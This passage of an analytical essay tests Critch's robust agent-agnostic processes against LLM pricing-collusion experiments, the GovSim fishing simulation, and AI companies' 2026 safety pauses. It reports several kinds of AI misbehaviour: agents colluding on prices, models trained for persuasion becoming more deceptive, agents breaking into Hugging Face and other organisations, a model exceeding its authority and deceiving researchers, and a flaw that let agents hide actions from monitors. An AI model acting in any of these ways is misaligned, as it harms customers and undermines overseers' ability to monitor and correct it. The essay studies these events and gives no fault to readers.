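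A simple incentive model can explain why both stations have to adopt the software before competition weakens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each station earns €100 a day when both charge a high price and €60 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns €150 a day until the rival matches it. Both then charge the low price for a day before returning to the high one. If the rival is a person who responds after a day, the station gains €50 by undercutting and then loses €40, so it comes out €10 ahead. If the rival is software that responds within an hour, the station gains only about €2 before losing €40. When only one station has the software, that station can still profitably undercut its slower rival, so competition continues.

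The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. However, the model doesn't explain why margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The delay suggests that the software had to learn that undercutting would fail.

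Before anyone had the data, economists had some models that could produce this result and others that produced different ones. According to Assad and colleagues, some theorists expected pricing software to encourage collusion, while others thought better demand forecasts might tempt firms to undercut the collusive price. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay showed that simple algorithms can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. Among the online retailers they studied, firms that could change prices only weekly charged about 30 per cent more for the same products than the fastest firm did. In their work, prices can rise when just one seller has the faster technology, but prices did not rise in German postcodes with one adopter. So an incentive model explains what happened at the petrol stations, but economics did not clearly predict it.

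### The same incentives with different instructions

Researchers can control a simulated market much more tightly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each firm's agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula, and could communicate with its rival only through prices. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. With production costs of $1, the equilibrium price for a single round was $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged $1.92.

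Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. One set repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that the cheaper firm usually sells more. Prices settled above the competitive level under both. They averaged about $1.69 with the reminder. They were considerably higher with the warning about profitability, and the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

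Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly, when the products differed in quality, and when each firm had different instructions. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 and the warning about profitability. The average price was $1.79, but profits were only 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Across these changes, then, prices stayed above the competitive level, but profits did not always stay close to the monopoly level.

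In a similar experiment with auctions, two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, and changing one sentence in their instructions changed their average profit. It was 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the instructions pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits for the winner, and 0.6 per cent when they pointed out that higher bids win more often. The payoffs were identical in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from the payoffs alone.

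Fish and colleagues also changed the agents' plans. They rewound the pricing runs, erased an agent's notes, and gave it a plan to avoid a price war, which raised its next price by 3.9 cents on average. Plans to undercut the rival lowered it by 3.8 cents. These effects are small compared with a monopolist's 92-cent markup over cost, but they show that an agent's expectations can change the price when its incentives stay the same.

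Fish and colleagues also used these runs to estimate how each firm's price varied with both firms' prices in the previous round, which gives a rough measurement of a control loop. If both prices drop 10 cents below their usual level, the estimates for agents with the warning about profitability imply that prices will be 5.9 cents below it after one round and less than 1 cent below it after five. For agents with the reminder about selling more, the gap is 3 cents after one round. The estimates are only correlations, and they leave most of the variation in prices unexplained. But they illustrate how a process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, in Critch's terms, because prices recover from a disturbance but the level they return to depends on the agents' instructions.

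In the standard theory of collusion, firms keep prices high only if they care enough about future profits. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding to the agents' instructions that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, and the average price hardly changed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a result much closer to the theory. Its agents had a definite discount factor, which sets how much a future dollar is worth today. Patient agents reached high prices, and agents that cared only about the present priced competitively. The results may differ because "sooner is better" doesn't specify how much better.

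### Four models in eleven markets

The most direct substitution test so far is *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026). Lee simulated a market with four firms and changed only which language models ran them. Lee used small, cheap models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. The setups were each model running all four firms, each pair of models running two firms apiece, and all four models running one firm each. Lee ran each of these eleven markets 20 times, for 200 rounds per run.

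Here the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows seven of the eleven markets, with profits measured on a scale from 0% (full competition) to 100% (a monopolist that owns all four firms). The last column is the number of runs that reached at least 60%.

| Models running the firms | Average price | Average profit on the scale | Runs at 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
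| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 16 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 5 of 20 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 19 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 5 of 20 |
| All four | 1.41 | 2% | 3 of 20 |

The GPT firms made poor profits because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. This left customers worse off too.

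Every firm in these markets had the same incentive to undercut its rivals. If the other three charged the monopoly price, a firm that cut its own price to 1.50 would raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet average profits ranged from below the competitive level to almost the monopoly level. Only the market with Gemini and Claude reached at least 60% on the scale in nine runs out of ten, so that outcome falls far short of being robust when all these replacements are allowed. A vaguer outcome, prices above the competitive level, does better because the average price was above that level in all eleven markets. But it covers everything from slightly raised prices to prices higher than a monopolist would choose.

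The difference often came from how a model started and when it stopped adjusting. Gemini opened at 3.00 every time and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price in the next round only about one time in five. High prices in these markets seem to last mainly through inertia, whereas the petrol stations' software punished price cuts at once. Prices can therefore be equally persistent in two markets even if only one of them has much of a control loop.

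Before presenting the results, Lee reasoned that if collusion depends on firms being able to predict each other, mixed markets should be less collusive and settle less often. On average, mixed markets were not clearly less collusive. Markets without GPT settled about as often whether they were mixed or not, while two GPT firms were enough to keep almost any market from settling. Lee had not expected any consistent pattern in which model earned more, but in the two-model markets DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT.

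The older economic theory of price leadership explains part of this ranking. In that theory, the firm that keeps the price up loses sales to followers that charge slightly less. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, DeepSeek charged six cents less on average and earned considerably more. But the theory doesn't predict which AI model will lead, because that depends on tendencies the models acquired in training.

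The number of firms also matters, as economists would expect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the measured effect of collusion falls from 36 per cent with three patient agents to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When language models competed against Q-learning programs, which learn prices by trial and error, prices stayed near the competitive level. But Lee's Claude firms kept most of a monopolist's profit in a market of four, so the number of firms needed to restore competition may depend on the model.

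In Lee's results, the differences between Claude or Gemini on one side and DeepSeek or GPT on the other are statistically solid, but most of the effects of mixing models are not. Lee also used only one set of instructions and the lowest reasoning setting. Larger models that reason before they set a price may behave differently.

### Owners who can switch models

A defender of RAAPs can reasonably reply to Lee that nobody would keep using a pricing agent that drives away customers. A fair substitution test allows only agents that could get and keep the role, and GPT-5 nano would probably be replaced. Readers can tell from Lee's figures which models would keep the role.

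Suppose two owners each control two of the four firms, and each owner chooses one model for both of its firms. The table gives the average profit of the owner choosing the row, on the same scale as before.

| Own model | Rival uses Gemini | Rival uses Claude | Rival uses DeepSeek | Rival uses GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72% | 88% | 59% | 52% |
| **Claude** | 95% | 79% | 27% | 25% |
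| **DeepSeek** | 87% | 39% | 24% | 26% |
| **GPT** | 17% | −32% | −48% | −15% |

When one owner uses Claude and the other uses Gemini, neither can do better by switching models. No other pair in the table is stable in this way. The Claude-Gemini market is also the most profitable of Lee's eleven, and its customers do about as badly as they would under a monopoly.

The owners' incentives may determine which models they choose, and those models determine the price. If a regulator forced one owner to replace Claude with DeepSeek, that owner's profit would fall from 95 to 87 per cent, and the owner would want to switch back. This resembles a RAAP much more than Lee's separate markets do, because the owner's incentive brings back the old outcome after someone replaces an agent. It is also an ordinary equilibrium argument, which doesn't require Critch's idea of a RAAP.

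But this calculation is fragile. The gap between 95 and 87 per cent is small for averages of 20 runs. Real owners also don't have a table like this, so they would have to find the best model by trying several, while the companies that make the models keep changing them.

### A ban with penalties and a ban without

The experiments above mostly change the agents or their instructions. Lee describes one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) that changed the rules too. They had language models run two firms that chose how much to sell instead of what to charge. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: without rules, with instructions that prohibited collusion, and with an outside system that enforced the prohibition.

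Enforcement reduced collusion, but the written prohibition did not. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. This doesn't show that the models are interchangeable, because the comparison is between mixed and same-model pairs, not between individual models. But the results do favour Critch's practical advice to change the structure around the agents, at least over telling the agents not to collude, which is the weakest way of changing them.

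An incentive model predicts this result because a penalty lowers the profit from colluding, while a sentence in the instructions doesn't change it. A tax worked for the same reason in the game with ten firms and human review. But that kind of model can't explain why a sentence made so much difference in the auctions of Fish and colleagues. Perhaps their sentence described how the agents could pursue their goal, while the prohibition required them to give up some of it.

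### Five agents and one lake

Agents can also ruin a resource they share, which is closer to how the production web ends than high prices are. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk to each other. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. A run counts as a success if the stock lasts a year.

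The five agents can take a total of 50 tons of fish a month, or 10 tons each, and the lake will always refill. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others keep to 10, the first month ends with 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second month ends with 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, which empties the lake. The other four could prevent this by cutting their own catches to 7.5 tons each, but the agent taking 20 tons would then catch more than twice as much as each of them.

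All but the most powerful models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication was critical to success. Agents also did much better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

This counts against agent-agnosticism, because the choice of model could decide whether the fish survived. It also counts against a purely economic explanation. In the standard account of a tragedy of the commons, agents overfish because they are selfish, but Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to models that could not work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. Better models may not make that mistake, so the results from 2024 are weak evidence about how current models would behave, or about Critch's companies, whose software is extremely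 competent.

Manheim (2018) described the general pattern in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. In one of his models, several agents each push a system in a direction that benefits them up to a limit. No agent can pass the limit alone, but together they can, and any push beyond it harms the goal it was meant to serve. Five agents that each catch 15 tons fit this description, because they take 75 tons and the safe total is 50. Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure, which appeared in the AI safety literature three years before Critch's post, makes no assumption about the type of agent involved. However, he did not claim that the failure would return after somebody replaced the agents.

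### Competing for customers and votes

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents and observed their effect on the market. In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), Batu El and James Zou instead studied how competition affects the agents. They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. Training the models on what won the audience over made them more successful but less honest.

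| Setting | Gain from training | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so the largest may sound worse than it is. Going from one misleading post in a hundred to almost three would be an increase of about 189 per cent.

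This result supports Critch's case better than the pricing experiments do, because it shows how pressure to win can make an acceptable system worse without anyone asking for that. If every seller trained its model this way, the gains in sales would largely cancel out and the extra deception would remain. But El and Zou compared models before and after training, not with and without rivals. A monopolist that trained its model to please customers might get the same dishonesty, in which case the cause would be the reward for approval.

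The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom predicted this kind of effect in 1991. They showed that if an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers will neglect the rest. Here, honesty is harder to measure than sales. Their model explains why the trained systems drift, and it also suggests weakening the reward or measuring honesty too as a remedy.

The experiment is a weak substitution test because El and Zou trained only two small language models, too few to show that any model would drift toward dishonesty. A proper test would include models whose developers had trained them hard to be honest, and would let the sellers choose between those models and less honest ones.

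### From four firms to an economy

High prices are awkward evidence for Critch's production web. Firms that collude sell less and compete less fiercely, whereas competition forces the companies in his story to produce as much as they can. If pricing software learns not to undercut rivals, a company that keeps its human managers may survive more easily, since nobody is pushing prices below its costs. The collusion experiments fit better with his fast version of the story, in which automated organisations cooperate very well with each other at everyone else's expense.

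The simulations also leave out most of what is supposed to make the process robust. No firm goes bankrupt, no newcomer enters the market, investors can't move their money, and governments can't loosen their rules to attract business. If a defender of RAAPs discounts Lee's results because real owners would replace unprofitable models, then these experiments can't confirm Critch's claim either, since they lack the force he relies on.

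The German petrol stations don't have this problem, because they are real businesses with owners and could go bankrupt. But the outcome there is a price difference of a few cents per litre of fuel, in a market where drivers can compare prices on their phones and each station sells nearly the same thing. The result may apply to other markets with few sellers and visible prices. We can learn very little from it about whether companies would give software control over their strategy, or whether governments could take that control back.

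Small experiments can tell us about large markets when the same mechanism operates in both, which is why the law of demand holds in a classroom auction and in a national economy. But the four-firm markets give little reason to expect their results to hold at larger scale, since changing the model or a sentence in the instructions, or adding one competitor, can transform the outcome. Larger markets might average out such peculiarities, or might magnify them if they all run on the same two or three models.

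A more informative experiment would give people their own money and let them choose, instruct and replace the agents that run their firms. New firms could enter, and the experimenters would assign the first set of models at random. They would then remove one model, or pay some owners to keep a cautious one, and see whether the market returned to its previous state. If it did so from many different starting points, the process would have passed a test that no existing simulation includes. If it settled in a different state each time, the first set of agents would have affected the outcome.

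## Do AI companies' safety pledges and pauses fit the claim?

In 2026, two leading AI companies came close to running such an experiment on themselves by repeatedly holding back training or new models while their rivals carried on. The results bear on an example from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which counts AI companies' race to the bottom on safety standards as a RAAP.

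### What should happen to a careful company?

On a strong reading, Critch's claim means that one company's restraint either won't last or won't make any difference. The company would lose customers and investors to less careful rivals, then either abandon its standards or shrink while those rivals determine how fast AI develops. This should happen whichever company holds back, and whatever its reasons.

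If incentives are the whole explanation, the result depends on the company's situation. Suppose that a pause lowers the probability of a serious accident by *p*, and that the accident would cost the company itself *D* in lawsuits and lost business. The pause costs the company *C* if its rivals carry on and nothing if they pause too, which they do with probability *q*. A company that looks only at its own finances will pause if

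*p* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

A large lead makes *C* smaller, because the company can stop for a while and still be ahead. The table gives an invented example in which an accident does $500 billion of total damage. In the first row, the company would bear a fifth of that, and a pause would lower the risk by one percentage point. Each later row changes one thing.

| Situation | Expected saving | Expected cost | Does the company pause? |
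|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |
| After an accident of its own, it thinks a pause lowers the risk by three points | $3 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Courts would make it bear half the damage | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Its rivals are 60% likely to pause too | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Yes |
| A long lead cuts the cost to a quarter | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

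In the first row, a pause would prevent an expected $5 billion of damage to society, but the company refuses because most of that damage would fall on other people. The strong reading also predicts a refusal, so a refusal doesn't help us choose between the two accounts. A lasting pause is harder to reconcile with the strong reading, and its timing may suggest which incentive produced it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

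In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

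This is probably the best evidence for Critch in the companies' own policies. Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a careful company could succeed, yet the company gave up its strictest promise for fear of falling behind. But the incentive account explains the same decision, and also why the size of the lead matters. On the strong reading, even a company with a large lead should eventually yield to competitive pressure. The exception for leaders therefore favours incentives slightly, though it requires no sacrifice from Anthropic until the company has such a lead and has to decide whether to pause.

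Since April 2025, OpenAI's counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A clause like this is close to a written control loop in which a rival's release triggers a lower standard. If every developer had one, the least careful company could lead all the others to lower their standards, and it wouldn't matter which company that was, so the process would be agent-agnostic in Critch's sense.

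The clause might also discourage developers from weakening safeguards. At the German petrol stations, software that matched price cuts at once seems to have made undercutting pointless. Similarly, a developer has less to gain from weakening its safeguards first if it expects OpenAI to weaken its own in response. So the clause shows that OpenAI expects competitive pressure, but not whether that pressure will weaken safeguards. A developer that cited a rival's release and then relaxed a safeguard would be evidence for Critch's loop.

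### Five pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic held something back at least five times between the summer and the end of November.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations |
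| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model gained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, until January | No incident, according to its chief executive |

Each of the first four followed trouble with the company's own models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". A company that has had its own accident has reason to raise its estimates of both *p* and *D* in the inequality.

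A rival's accident should raise *p* almost as much, since the leading companies build similar systems in similar ways. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, evidently didn't think other companies would draw that lesson on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he urged every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

Publicity may matter as much as the accident itself. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. An accident that no outsider knows about does little harm to the company responsible, so a purely selfish company would have less reason to change course after it.

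We can explain the first four pauses without assuming concern for the common good. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026), calling the summer's slowdowns a good first step but saying he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### How OpenAI's pauses ended

The September pause lasted 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and they practise on stored copies of web content instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

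OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring during the summer. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models do, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. If the total supply is fixed, those models get about 83 per cent of the computing power they would otherwise have.

OpenAI resumed training quickly, but with stricter safeguards than before. This is some evidence against the strong reading, since a race to the bottom should have returned OpenAI to its old standards or lower ones. It is less certain how much safer the new arrangements are. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds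 of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The stricter rules are a better test of Critch's claim than the pause was, because OpenAI has to accept their drawbacks for as long as it keeps them. If training on the live internet makes a rival's models much better, the strong reading predicts that OpenAI will reconnect its own models to the internet.

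OpenAI also replaced GPT-6.1 Astra fairly soon. It had planned to release the model in October but cancelled it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays reports that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the planned release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives the margin as 5.5 per cent and the cost as one-twentieth.

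If those figures are right, OpenAI refused to release a model it considered unsafe and didn't fall behind. It also had a commercial reason to refuse, because few businesses want an assistant that does things they haven't authorised. This episode therefore fits the incentive account well, but it is little evidence about risks that customers wouldn't notice.

A defender of RAAPs can point out that the race continued. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, the danger that worries many people who want to slow down. OpenAI lost a little time and caught up, like the straggler on the way to the restaurant. Critch's claim about safety standards fits these events poorly, but a broader claim that companies will keep building more powerful AI fits them much better.

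Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Anthropic launched the model on 22 September, two days after OpenAI began its 11-day pause in training. The launch was not a response to the pause, because no company can build such a model in two days. OpenAI itself released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at about the same time. A pause in training delays future models but doesn't affect current sales, so this one probably cost OpenAI little. It shows that a company can afford a small amount of restraint, but we still don't know what would happen to one that stopped for a year.

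### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is a harder case for the strong reading. The company moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Amodei also said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months.

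On those figures, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of even the smallest usual lead over China. Anthropic may not have had any lead over OpenAI, which had claimed less than two weeks earlier to have the better public model. If Anthropic was level or behind, the strong reading doesn't explain the delay, and neither does a lead or a recent accident.

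Self-interest might still explain the pause. Anthropic is using the extra time partly to stop hackers from stealing its models and research secrets, which protects its business as well as the public. The company had also just gone public, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts its value at around $1.3 trillion. An accident that cut its share price by a tenth would therefore cost shareholders about $130 billion. The six-week delay would be worth it on those grounds alone if the extra safety work reduced the chance of such an accident by at least one percentage point for every $1.3 billion the delay cost.

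Anthropic had already had its own accidents that summer, so nobody can tell how a company without that experience would have behaved. KTVU's list of incidents includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which leaves few leading American developers to compare them with.

The difference between what Anthropic does alone and what Amodei wants the law to require of everyone is a better clue to his reasons. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on later models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Amodei suggested Congress require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

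The inequality explains the difference. A law that binds every rival makes *q* equal to 1, so a company can wait without falling behind. The strong reading explains why Anthropic doesn't adopt the longer wait alone, but not why it accepts the shorter one. Competition seems to reduce the restraint a company will accept, but not to zero.

Anthropic might still shorten the delay or drop the 14-day wait. In early December it was too soon to know, since training was not due to start until January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February at least tied a pause to the state of its safeguards, which outsiders could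 try to check.

### Can careful companies pull others up?

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

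This is a control loop too, since rivals learn from recruits that they are losing talent and respond by copying the practice. It could work whichever company started it, so it would be a beneficial RAAP of the kind Critch allows for. But Amodei has an obvious interest in believing in it, and he gives no figures. Thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they think it will help them get the job. The loop should work best for practices that recruits can easily see and describe.

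A company that raises safety standards may also speed up the AI race. Amodei says a company has more influence when it is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's example leads others to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

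The reaction to Amodei's September essay gives the theory some support. He called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

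OpenAI followed Anthropic's example and matched its promise, whereas on the strong reading, rivals should have taken advantage of Anthropic's restraint or ignored it. But OpenAI gave up little by matching the promise, and thezvi says that the companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Competition may therefore have weakened the promise after it spread.

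### Why they ask someone else to stop them

In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It described intense competitive pressure on every company and country "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. Those who signed included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

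When senior people at rival companies describe the same pressure, it probably comes more from their shared situation than from one company's culture, which supports agent-agnosticism. But they also have a reason to exaggerate, because saying that competition leaves them no choice gives them an excuse to carry on. Within weeks of the statement, both companies had slowed some of their work, so they had at least some choice.

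Amodei's September plan likewise left most of the slowing down to joint action. Companies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would help with the legally difficult parts. The usual reason for acting together, given in a report summary published by Fudan University, is that a laboratory that stops while its competitors advance falls behind and achieves little for safety. The report therefore recommends a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and others can verify that they have.

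By December, the companies had produced more proposals than agreements. Pachocki suggested that leading developers set a shared limit on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. They would not exceed it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he named no first threshold and that no binding deal exists. Techniques that improve a model's reasoning can make it more capable without changing its perplexity, so companies could obey the limit and keep competing in other ways.

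Cynics see self-interest in the calls to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules more easily than small ones. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the September essay was marketing before Anthropic's stock market debut. Companies with either motive could still be sincerely concerned, but they would also stand to profit from asking for restraint, which is one more reason to give the calls less weight than the delays.

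OpenAI's behaviour fits the marketing theory less well. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the company postponed its stock market listing while it continued its safety work. They also list obstacles to a joint slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

Governments were mostly unwilling to enforce one. Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, but eleven weeks after the first essay, Axios found no new laws or real enforcement.

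Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Companies make the same argument about their rivals. Critch's idea highlights this repetition, and how the race between companies and the race between countries each give participants in the other a reason to continue. Each race alone is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if racing is the best choice whatever the others do. The delays of 2026 suggest that racing is sometimes not the best choice for companies over a few weeks.
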